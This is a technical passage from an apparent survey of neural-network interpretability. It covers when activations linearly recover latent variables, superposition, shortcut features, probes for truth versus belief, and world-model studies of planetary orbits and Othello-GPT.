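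None of this connects the networks to the causes of the data. Two classifiers that rely on the same fur texture would satisfy the theorem just as well as two that recognise species.

### The world in place of the second network

The same algebra can connect a network to latent variables if the world takes the place of the second network. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, assume that z is a point on the unit sphere in d dimensions. Each class c has its own point v_c on the sphere, and the examples of that class cluster around it:

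p(z | c) ∝ exp(κ v_c·z),

where κ sets how tight the clusters are. The class points have to be numerous and spread out, the function g must never turn two different z into the same x, and the network needs as many activations in its last layer as there are latent dimensions.

If the classes are equally common, Bayes's rule gives the true probability of each class as

p(c | x) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σₖ exp(κ vₖ·z).

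This has the same form as the network's own output. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, reaches its minimum when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Comparing log-ratios then gives (w_a − w_b)·h(x) = κ(v_a − v_b)·z for every pair of classes, so h(x) = Az.

Although the network is trained only to name the class, it recovers every dimension of z because, in this process, moving z along any dimension changes the odds between some of the classes. The argument wouldn't cover a latent variable that had no effect on the odds.

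In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear map from the activations explained 99.8% of the variance of the latent variables when there were five of them, 97.2% with ten and 82.1% with twenty. With five latent variables but much tighter clusters, the figure fell to 65.5%. The theorem describes only the optimum, so these lower figures are failures of training and don't contradict it. But twenty latent variables is very few for data such as photographs or text.

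Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks on images rendered from known latent variables. For one set of coloured shapes, a linear decoder's estimate of the object's angle had a correlation of 0.04 with the true angle when decoded from raw pixels, and 0.93 when decoded from a network trained only to classify the shapes. This comparison doesn't show how well the angle could have been decoded from an untrained network. For real photographs, they used labels from human annotators. Linear decoders predicted most of these labels better than chance from trained networks, and some, such as whether a picture was unusually dark, from untrained networks too. The researchers acknowledge that such labels are probably not the true latent variables, so the photograph results show that the labels can be decoded but support the theorem only indirectly.

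### More latent variables than dimensions

The theorem is harder to apply when a layer uses superposition. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) combines the theorem with sparse coding in a three-step argument. First, training makes the activations a linear function of the latent variables. Second, sparse coding separates the variables. Third, since nobody can check the result against the true latent variables, tests of interpretability are used instead.

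They illustrate the first step with pictures. Adding a vision network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball gives nearly its activations for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the match was well above the baseline for activations but not for pixels. However, exact addition can't fully describe how a network represents pictures, because a blue triangle with a red square would have the same sum as a blue square with a red triangle. Klindt and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They also acknowledge that the theorem requires as many dimensions as latent variables, although they are interested in sparse coding because of the case where there are fewer dimensions than latent variables.

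In October 2026, Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, addressed this gap. They assume that the true probabilities of the labels have the form softmax(W*z), where softmax is the formula used above to turn scores into probabilities. The number that matters is then the rank of W*, which is the number of independent combinations of latent variables on which the labels depend. If the layer has at least that many dimensions, the best possible activations are

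h(x) = Az + ν(z),

where ν(z) is a part that the readout ignores and that can take any form. If the layer has fewer dimensions, the best activations are generally not linear in z at all. A linear map into too few dimensions sends some changes in z to zero. The network's predictions then stay constant along those changes while the true probabilities vary, and bending the map locally reduces the loss.

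In this theorem, superposition is possible only when the labels depend on many sparse latent variables, z, through a smaller number of combinations, A*z. The network then learns those combinations, and if A* maps different sparse values of z to different combinations, sparse coding can in principle recover every latent variable. The task compresses the latent variables, and the network has enough dimensions to represent the combinations.

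The toy model of Elhage and colleagues differs in that each sparse variable matters separately, and neither theorem settles that case. The positive theorem requires enough dimensions, and the negative one assumes that the latent variables fill a region of space, which strictly sparse variables don't.

Simulations of the compressed case show a large gap between recovery in principle and recovery in practice. With supervision, sparse inference recovered the latent variables almost perfectly. A linear decoder explained only a fraction of their variance, about equal to the number of combinations divided by the number of latent variables. Dictionary learning without labels reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when only one was active at a time, and did notably worse when more were active.

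Activations can be a linear function of the latent variables even when no linear function recovers those variables from the activations, as the linear decoder's poor result illustrates. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that, ignoring constant factors, recovering 100 active variables out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with nonlinear methods and about 20,000 with linear ones. A typical transformer layer has 4,096 dimensions. If such a layer held a million sparse variables, linear probes would give wrong values for many of them.

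### From a mixture to single variables

Even with enough dimensions, each activation in h(x) = Az can mix all the latent variables. Zhou and Klindt prove that each neuron can correspond to exactly one latent variable under strict conditions. The layer must have exactly as many neurons as there are latent variables, the latent variables and activations must be nonnegative, and training must favor the solution with the smallest activations among those that are equally accurate. When they allowed negative latent variables, the neurons matched the latent variables much less well.

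*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, October 2026) starts from the Gaussian case, where statistics of the latent variables can't help recover them. It builds on a theorem about LeJEPA, a method that trains an encoder to give successive observations similar representations while keeping the overall distribution Gaussian. According to the theorem, if the latent state is Gaussian and changes over time by a simple linear rule, the best encoder recovers it up to a rotation.

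To undo the rotation, Zheng and colleagues look at the set of observed variables that each latent variable affects, which they call its footprint. Suppose an object's position affects three observed variables and its colour affects two others, for a total of five dependencies. Rotating position and colour by 45° produces two new variables that each affect all five observed variables, so there are now ten dependencies. DSReg therefore searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies. Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers the individual latent variables up to order and sign, provided that no two footprints are identical and that dependencies don't cancel out.

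In experiments with encoders trained on rendered images, DSReg did as well as a rotation fitted with the true latent variables, while standard ICA left the variables about as mixed as before. All the experiments used simulated or rendered data. The method would fail in the test-score example, because both abilities affect both tests. Text may often present the same problem, since a passage's topic and mood can each influence almost any word, which could make their effects hard to tell apart.

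### Do networks converge on one representation of reality?

The theorems apply only when someone has written down the data-generating process. There is also a more empirical argument: if networks with different designs and training data end up with the same representation, a natural explanation is that they were all trained on data from the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks are converging in this way. They treat images and text as projections of an underlying reality, Z, and expect networks to converge on a shared statistical model of it as they grow and learn more tasks. They reason that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger networks are more likely to find a good one.

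To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues found each item's k nearest neighbours in each network's activations and calculated the overlap between the two sets. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more overlap with one another. They also compared language models with vision models, using captions and images from Wikipedia, and the language models that predicted text better had more overlap with the vision models. They note that convergence may have limits because different senses carry different information, with touch, for example, conveying shape but not colour.

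Later work has weakened the evidence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two ways that network size alone raises similarity scores. With a fixed number of examples, measures that compare the whole arrangement of points give wider networks higher scores, even if the networks are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304. The paper corrected for both effects by shuffling which items belong together and measuring how much similarity remained by chance.

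After the correction, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. The networks' representations still matched in which items are neighbours, including between vision and language, but not in the distances between items. This finding is narrower than a shared model of reality, but it is still striking for networks that learn only from captions or only from pixels.

Some of the similarity also comes from the architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters using CKA, a measure of the whole arrangement that equals 1 for a perfect match. Models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained models 0.612, so training made them less alike. CKA is one of the measures that size inflates, so these scores may be too high. The paper concludes that models share a representation of their inputs but differ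 in how they reason with it.

It is also unclear what the networks would be converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports no consensus on this, and argues that the data, as well as the models, must explain part of the agreement. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds a philosophical objection, the disjunction problem. The elephant score raised the same problem, since it could represent either a species or a texture. Two networks whose scores followed the same texture would agree perfectly under either reading, so a similarity score can't show which reading is correct.

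Rotating one network's activations leaves every distance and every neighbour unchanged, so even a perfect score would not show which directions matter for features.

### What real training data can satisfy

Language models come closest to meeting the condition on labels, because they predict among tens of thousands of tokens and their training text covers a very wide range of situations. Training doesn't reach the optimum, but large models may get close enough for the linear relationship to hold approximately.

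The requirement that x reveal z completely is much less plausible. A photograph does not completely reveal an animal's size and distance, and a sentence about the animal leaves out far more.

The assumption that latent variables affect the log-probabilities of the labels linearly is harder to judge. Suppose the true cause is the time of year, and the log-probabilities of words about weather depend linearly on its sine and cosine. The network would then recover the sine and cosine linearly, not the time of year itself. These theorems guarantee recovery of whatever quantities affect the log-probabilities linearly, and those may be functions of the causes instead of the causes themselves. It is also an open question whether text has a single true set of sparse causes. Zhou and Klindt call this the largest gap in their account and think it may be a philosophical question.

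Suppose all the conditions hold and h(x) = Az exactly. The layer then contains the latent variables, but the layer's variables could still be different ones. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the vectors w_c. For any invertible matrix M, the label scores are Wh(x) = (WM⁻¹)(Mh(x)), so the predictions are the same in any choice of coordinates. ICA or sparse coding may pick out z, but they use the statistics of the data, not what later layers compute.

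Suppose two networks each have a layer that holds exactly the two abilities from the test scores, z₁ (numerical) and z₂ (verbal). The first network's later layers award a maths prize if z₁ exceeds 1 and a reading prize if z₂ exceeds 1. The second network's later layers admit a student to a school if z₁ + z₂ exceeds 1, and to its reading course if z₂ − z₁ exceeds 1. For the same students, the activations in that layer are identical, so any probe or dictionary trained on them would give the same result for both networks. Yet the first network bases its decisions on numerical and verbal ability, while the second uses general ability (z₁ + z₂) and a leaning towards reading (z₂ − z₁).

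## Mixtures and proxies in place of the true latent variables

The recovery theorems apply to a network that has enough dimensions and makes the best possible predictions. Trained networks often meet neither condition, and the variable that gives the lowest training loss may then match none of the latent variables. It may be a mixture, which combines several latent variables so that none can be recovered from it alone, or a proxy, which correlates with a latent variable in the training data but may not in other data.

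### Two variables in one dimension

The toy model of superposition covered above used independent variables, but Elhage and colleagues also tried variables that occur together. Take a and b, which might stand for the amount of fur and the size of the ears in a picture. They are either both zero or both active, and when they are active, each takes its own random value between 0 and 1. If the network has only one dimension to spare for the pair, it stores their principal component,

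h = (a + b)/√2,

and loses the difference, (a − b)/√2. To read back either variable, the network multiplies h by 1/√2, which gives (a + b)/2 both times. An input with a = 1 and b = 0.2 gives h ≈ 0.85, and both variables come back as 0.6. An input with a = b = 0.6 gives exactly the same h, so no later layer can tell the two inputs apart.

Training produces this because merging the variables gives a lower loss than the alternatives. Let p be the probability that the pair is active, and let both variables be equally important. Merging them gives an expected squared error of p/12. Storing only a gives p/3 − p²/4, as it did with independent variables. Storing them in opposite directions works well for independent sparse variables, but here it gives p/3, because whenever one variable is active the other interferes with it. At p = 0.05 the three errors are about 0.0042, 0.0160 and 0.0167, so merging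 has roughly a quarter of the error of either alternative.

Networks in these experiments merged variables only when they had too few dimensions, and otherwise stored correlated variables at right angles. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network on three pairs of correlated variables. When the pairs were very rarely active, the six directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As the pairs became active more often, the two directions in each pair gradually merged into one.

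Probing can easily fail to reveal the merger. At p = 0.05, a linear probe for a, given only h, explains 87% of the variance of a, and a probe for b does equally well. Most of that variance comes from whether the pair is active, which h indicates accurately. On inputs where the pair is active, h explains only half of the variance of a. A researcher who probed h for fur on a mixed set of photographs would probably report a fur feature, and one who probed it for ears would report an ear feature, although both would be describing h.

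### One neuron and four situations

Mixtures can arise for reasons other than lack of room. In the one-neuron example from Bricken and colleagues, four situations, A to D, are equally common. Even without superposition, the loss is lower when the neuron fires in both A and B (0.69) than when it fires only in A (0.82).

This is because the loss equals ln 4 minus the information that the neuron carries about the situation. A neuron that is on a quarter of the time carries 0.56 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), and one that is on half the time carries 0.69. An even split therefore gives a lower cross-entropy, regardless of what the situations in each half have in common. Pairing A with C or D would give the same loss, so two networks trained from different starting points could mix different situations.

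The result depends on the frequencies. Suppose A occurs half of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. A neuron for A alone then gives a loss of 0.55, and a neuron for A and B gives 0.61. A common latent variable can therefore get a neuron that represents it alone in a network that mixes the rarer ones. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, both neurons in the original example give a loss of exactly 0.5, so the loss does not favor the ambiguous one.

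Bricken and colleagues arrived at the example after trying to build networks without superposition. They even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed superposition, but single neurons still responded to several unrelated things. They concluded that language models trained on cross-entropy will generally end up with ambiguous neurons even when sparsity makes superposition impossible.

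A single neuron is an extreme case. If a second neuron fired in A and C, the pair would identify all four situations, even though neither neuron would correspond to any one of them. The layer would then hold the latent variables in another form, without losing any information. Merging fur and ears, by contrast, loses the difference between them.

### Easy correlates

A proxy can lower the training loss without containing the intended latent variable. For example, the texture of an animal's coat predicts its species in nearly every photograph. Robert Geirhos and other researchers named this pattern "shortcut learning" in 2020. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) recounts the history, including a 2019 case in which BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another by relying on superficial cues, such as the words the two sentences shared.

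Networks often rely on such cues because they learn them sooner. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that a cue which is frequent and strong enough dominates the output early on, while the network largely ignores the feature that matters. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), which concerns traces of the camera in image data, reviews evidence that networks rely on simple spurious features even when more informative ones are available but harder to learn.

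More data sometimes leads a network to use the intended rule instead of a shortcut. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. They score a rule by the bits needed to describe it plus the bits needed to describe the labels once the rule is known, and a lower total is better. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per example, while the intended rule takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.1. The shortcut has the lower total up to 2,500 examples, and the intended rule has the lower total after that. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved between features in the order this account predicts.

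By the same arithmetic, more data of a similar kind will not help if the shortcut predicts the training labels perfectly, because the intended rule then saves nothing per example to offset its extra length. Kasetty and colleagues also describe the opposite danger, in which extra data makes it worthwhile to learn complex but unreliable cues. Limiting the data can then make a network more robust.

### Strong and weak encodings

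Simplicity also affects variables that a network has learned properly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small four-layer network on lists of 32 binary inputs. One output was trained to match the value of a single input, and another to indicate whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The second task is much harder because changing any one of the four inputs changes the answer. The two answers were independent, and the remaining inputs were noise.

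The network learned the easy answer almost immediately and the hard one slowly, but by the end it gave both perfectly on lists it had not seen. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports, however, that in the layer just before the outputs, the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. When plotted along the two directions of greatest variance, the activations formed two clusters that matched the easy answer, and the plot showed no visible effect of the hard one.

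The network still used the hard variable. Adding or subtracting that variable's direction flipped the network's hard answers but did not affect the easy ones unless the change was extremely large. Flipping the hard answers also took a smaller change than flipping the easy ones.

The order of learning explained part of the gap, which narrowed when the network learned the hard answer first. Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network was perfectly accurate on both. One exception was an experiment with images, in which a residual network encoded shape more strongly than colour even though colour was easier to learn.

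The training task required both answers, so this isn't an example of a proxy replacing a latent variable, but it still matters for anyone searching for features. Lampinen and colleagues point out that many standard methods take variance as a measure of importance. Such methods would find the easy variable and could miss the hard one. In a comparison of whole networks, one trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task. A researcher may therefore find a simple correlate of the intended variable in a network that also computes with the intended variable.

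### Sentence patterns in place of subject matter

Newer evidence of shortcuts comes from language models. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use the grammatical pattern of a question as a sign of its subject area. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on about 21,600 facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a book's author, had its own sequence of parts of speech. They then asked for the same facts using the grammatical pattern of a different subject area.

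| Model and pattern | Original wording | Synonyms | Antonyms | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, own pattern | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| 1B, other pattern | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 13B, own pattern | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 13B, other pattern | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

Accuracy fell by about half when only the pattern changed, and the drop was no smaller for the larger model. Replacing key words with their antonyms made almost no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same. In the paper's opening example, a model answers "France" to the nonsensical question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" That example is unusual, though, because the fine-tuned models mostly failed on random words, so the pattern alone was not enough.

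The design probably exaggerates the effect. To avoid giving away the subject area, Shaib and colleagues wrote every prompt as a neutral statement that one thing is associated with another. The pattern was often the best clue to the intended fact, so using it was sensible. Tests on models without this special training gave mixed results. On a sentiment task with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B's score fell from 0.85 to 0.48 when the pattern came from another subject area. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 4 Maverick's score barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.81.

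### Orbits without Newton?

In physics, the right variables are known, so it is easier to tell what a network has failed to learn. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens. The network received only positions, with each coordinate divided into 7,000 bins, and had to predict the next ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet would stay where it was.

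The researchers then asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, by which the force between a planet and its star is

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the network to output the force, which means that they continued training all its weights on a small set of labelled examples. If the network already organised orbits by masses and distances, a few labels should have been enough. But with labels for 1% of the positions in our own solar system, its predictions were poor.

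For a larger set of simulated systems, Vafa and colleagues ran a symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits the network's predictions. They repeated it on five random samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they ran the search on the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law in all five samples. They conclude that the network relies on separate rules for particular slices of the data.

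The simulator's design complicates this conclusion. It draws the masses and the size and shape of each orbit at random, then solves Kepler's equation to find each planet's place on its ellipse at each moment. Force is a function of these latent variables, but the simulator can generate the data without calculating it. A network that recovered the size and shape of the ellipse would arguably be closer to the data-generating process than one that computed forces.

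Second, a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but also takes more force to accelerate. The positions therefore don't determine the strength of the force. Vafa and colleagues compensated by supplying the force at two points of every test orbit, leaving only the effect of distance to infer. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses, and the regression again returned a wrong formula.

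They found something similar in Othello, a board game in which the legal moves depend on where all the tiles lie. When they fine-tuned networks trained on lists of moves to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the true one, which is all that predicting legal moves requires. Still, the networks had learned a good deal about the board from their training on moves. A transformer trained on games learned to identify which colour had more tiles with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

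### Replies to the orbit study

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning alters the network it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the trained weights fixed and fitted a linear probe for force. On orbits outside the training distribution, the probe's predictions correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for the same probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and the researchers think fine-tuning on such narrow data overwrote what the network had encoded about speed and distance.

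Fine-tuning can also err in the other direction and overstate what a network had learned. In a simulated supernova that the networks had never learned to predict well, a probe for internal energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, evidently because the network learned the quantity during the test.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, instead blame the division of coordinates into bins. Two neighbouring positions can fall into different bins, whose learned vectors start out unrelated. In the original network, the best linear prediction of a coordinate from these vectors had an R² of only 0.86, which is too imprecise for calculating distances. They trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, with noise added to keep long predictions stable, and varied how many past positions each network could use.

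| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape and size of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

On this interpretation, a network given a long history of positions fits an ellipse and continues the curve, as Kepler did, while a network given only two positions has to work with forces, as Newton did. The network with the long history predicted more accurately but encoded force less precisely.

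It is doubtful that the probes in either reply show a network computing with force. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(next) ≈ 2r(now) − r(previous) + acceleration × Δt²,

and the acceleration is proportional to the force on a given planet. If a layer contains the last two positions and the predicted next one in linear form, a linear probe can work out the force by addition and subtraction, even if the network never did. Any network that predicts orbits accurately is likely to pass this test approximately. None of the three studies changed the encoding of force inside a network to see whether the predicted orbit would bend accordingly. The failed fine-tuning does not prove that the original network lacked Newtonian force, and the successful probes do not prove that it used it.

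In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (November 2026) trained orbit transformers to predict the next position and, from the same activations, physical quantities such as force or angular momentum. Training on angular momentum improved long forecasts, even though the network did not use that extra output when generating them. But a better readout of a physical quantity, or a more accurate estimate of acceleration, did not necessarily make long forecasts more reliable. Even a quantity that researchers train into the activations may therefore contribute little to the predictions.

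### Truth and what people believe

Researchers often look for a direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. In ordinary examples, truth correlates with at least two other properties, whether most people believe the statement and whether the sentence is likely to appear in a text. Language models train on text that people wrote, and the truth of a statement affects that text mainly through what the writers believed. A model could therefore predict most text well by tracking those beliefs.

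The following statements separate truth from common belief.

| | Widely believed | Not widely believed |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is in France. | A day on Venus is longer than its year. |
| False | Goldfish forget everything within seconds. | Paris is in Peru. |

Most lists of true and false statements come almost entirely from the top left and bottom right cells, where truth and common belief agree. If 950 out of 1,000 statements do, a probe that detects only common belief will score 95%. It will get all 50 statements in the other two cells wrong, so a researcher would need to test it on statements like those to tell whether it detects truth or common belief.

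Negation separates truth from the likelihood of the wording. "Paris is not in Peru" is true, but hardly anyone would write it, so a probe that tracked likely wording would tend to label it false, while one that tracked truth would label it true. This test can't rule out that the probe tracks common belief, because everyone also believes that Paris is not in Peru. Popular misconceptions can rule that out, but encyclopaedias correct many of them, so the probe might still track what a reference work would say. A statement such as "48,317 × 29 = 1,401,193" is a stricter test, because it is true and probably nobody holds a belief about it. If the probe labelled such statements correctly, that would be good evidence of a variable for correct arithmetic, which may have nothing to do with truth in general.

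Failure is also hard to interpret, because the choice of examples can create a mixture that the network does not have. Suppose a layer encodes truth along a direction t and common belief along a perpendicular direction c, so that each statement's activations are ±t ± c around some centre. If a researcher takes only statements from the top left and the bottom right, and subtracts the average activations of the false ones from those of the true ones, the result points along t + c. A misconception such as the one about goldfish lies at c − t, and its projection onto the researcher's direction is

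(t + c)·(c − t) = |c|² − |t|².

If the network encodes belief three times as strongly as truth, this is positive, and the probe labels the misconception as true. The network in this example still has a separate variable for truth, which later layers could use. The results of Lampinen and colleagues make such unequal strengths quite plausible, since common belief may well be easier than truth to learn from text.

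Including all four kinds of statement in equal numbers solves this problem, because the contributions of belief cancel out and the difference between the averages points along t. However, researchers can balance the examples only for correlates they have thought of, such as common belief. The same difficulty applies to probes for lying, where the speaker's intention is a further variable.

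## Relative and transformed encodings

A network can track the true state of the world but appear not to, because it uses different variables from the ones a researcher looks for. Networks trained on Othello and on addition use variables other than the obvious ones, which are black and white for the discs and whole numbers for the sums. In Othello, this mismatch at first misled researchers about how the network stores the board.

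### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then turn to the player's colour, so a disc can change colour several times in a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play. Each token names a square, such as C4, and the network was trained only to predict the next token. The lists don't mention colours or show the board. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the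 training data excluded games that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7%. The same kind of probe never had an error rate below 25% on the untrained network, so it wasn't computing the board state by itself. They concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

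They also showed that the network uses it. They picked a disc, adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe reported the opposite colour, and let the network continue. The network then averaged 0.12 errors in predicting the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The intervention worked just as well for altered boards that no legal game can reach.

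Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. A linear probe for these labels was right on 99.6% of squares at the best layer, while linear probes for black and white were right on about 75%.

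### Why colour looked nonlinear

Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Let r be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Then

c = r·t.

| Player to move | Disc belongs to | t | r | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | Opponent | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
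| White | Player to move | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

No linear readout αr + βt + γ is positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. Its values in the two black rows add up to 2γ, so γ would have to be positive, but its values in the two white rows also add up to 2γ, so γ would have to be negative. If a layer stores r and t along separate directions, and represents colour only through them, a linear probe can't recover the colour, but a nonlinear probe can.

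The 75% accuracy fits this explanation. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on about 76.5% of squares (53% + 47%/2).

The network's task also depends on ownership. An empty square is a legal move if a straight line from it crosses one or more of "your" discs and ends at one of "mine". This rule is the same on every turn, whereas a rule in terms of black and white needs one version for black's turn and another for white's.

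Relative labels have a cost for anyone who keeps a running record, because every disc switches between "mine" and "yours" after each move. A transformer has no such running record to relabel, since it processes the whole list of moves at each turn. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier tokens, attend only to the current player's past moves and others only to the opponent's. The network therefore sorts moves by owner rather than by colour. (Language models may have something similar in emotion vectors that distinguish the present speaker from the other speaker.)

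Li and colleagues' first result showed only that the network had no direction for the variable they had chosen, though it had looked like evidence against the idea that networks store features as directions. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

### Do the two boards differ at all?

One could object that the two boards carry the same information, since anyone who knows the turn can convert one into the other (c = r·t and r = c·t), and the number of moves nearly always gives the turn. Nanda and colleagues raise a similar worry with an example from physics, in which a neuron's value is the square of the distance between two objects. The value could be a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and they suggest that the natural description may be "in the eye of the beholder".

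The objection is correct about information, but the two descriptions lead to different interventions. Suppose the activations contain r·v + t·u, where v and u are directions, and the four rows of the table are equally common. This sum is v + u for half of the black discs and −v − u for the other half, so the average for black discs is zero, as it is for white discs. Subtracting one average from the other is a common way to find a steering direction, but here it would give the zero vector.

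The direction v, by contrast, works on every turn. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the probe's direction at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per board, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Li and colleagues' method did about as well with black and white labels because it computes a new change for each set of activations, so it can push towards "mine" on Black's turns and towards "yours" on White's.

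The descriptions also make different predictions about new data. On Black's turns, c equals r, so a researcher using examples only from those turns would find an excellent linear probe for black discs. On White's turns, the same probe would get nearly every disc wrong. This failure is expected if the network has a direction for "mine", but not if it has one for "black". The choice of variable is therefore less arbitrary than the physics example suggests. What later layers can read in a single step depends on the network's weights, not on the observer.

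In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how much of the probes' success required the network to track flipped discs. Garg's baseline predicts each square from simple facts about the moves, such as who last played there and how long ago, without using the network or computing which discs have flipped.

| Labels | Baseline without flips | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 80% | 74.5% | 89.2% |
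| Mine, theirs, empty | 81% | 98.6% | 98.5% |

The linear probe for black and white does worse than the baseline, so its accuracy gives no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for ownership closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

The network probably uses other methods besides the relative board to compute legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves before the layer where their probes recovered the full board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Changing the encoded board in those positions still changed the predictions, leaving 0.11 errors instead of 1.99.

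### Later tests

Relative coding doesn't require a deep network. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a linear representation of the board appears even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, and it becomes stronger with depth.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves. The models predicted single moves well when given enough training games. Yuan and Søgaard also aligned the models' activations with one another, which they consider more direct evidence for a shared board than earlier probes. Like other similarity scores, agreement between the models can't show whether they encode colour or ownership.

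In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) varied the game of Othello. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost two trapped discs. In another, players may place a disc next to any of their own, and trapped discs leave the board. A third keeps the usual rules but scrambles which token stands for which square. The researchers trained transformers on single games and on equal mixtures of two, and linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked for every game. In the networks trained on mixtures, directions fitted to one set of rules could change the encoded board under the other set nearly as well as directions fitted to that other set.

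Comparing directions directly can be misleading, as the scrambled game shows. The directions for the normal and scrambled versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, no better than chance (1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles). After a single rotation of each layer's activation space, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. Chawla and colleagues also fitted one rotation to the activations of all layers together. When they applied it to a network partway through processing a normal game, the network predicted the right moves in the scrambled notation almost perfectly, except when they applied it at the last layer.

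In every game in these experiments, both players follow the same rules, so ownership is enough to decide which moves are legal. A harder test of the explanation would give Black and White different rules. The network would then also need to use whose turn it is, and computing colour directly might be useful.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the board is represented by 192 separate directions, three for each of the 64 squares. Their probe learns one vector for each square and one for each label, and multiplies them to get a direction for each combination. It reached 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters as the linear probes. Two dimensions were enough for the labels, one separating empty from occupied and the other separating the current player from the opponent. Interventions with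 this probe and with the ordinary directions both left almost no errors, so they don't show which description is right, although the shared structure is more compact.

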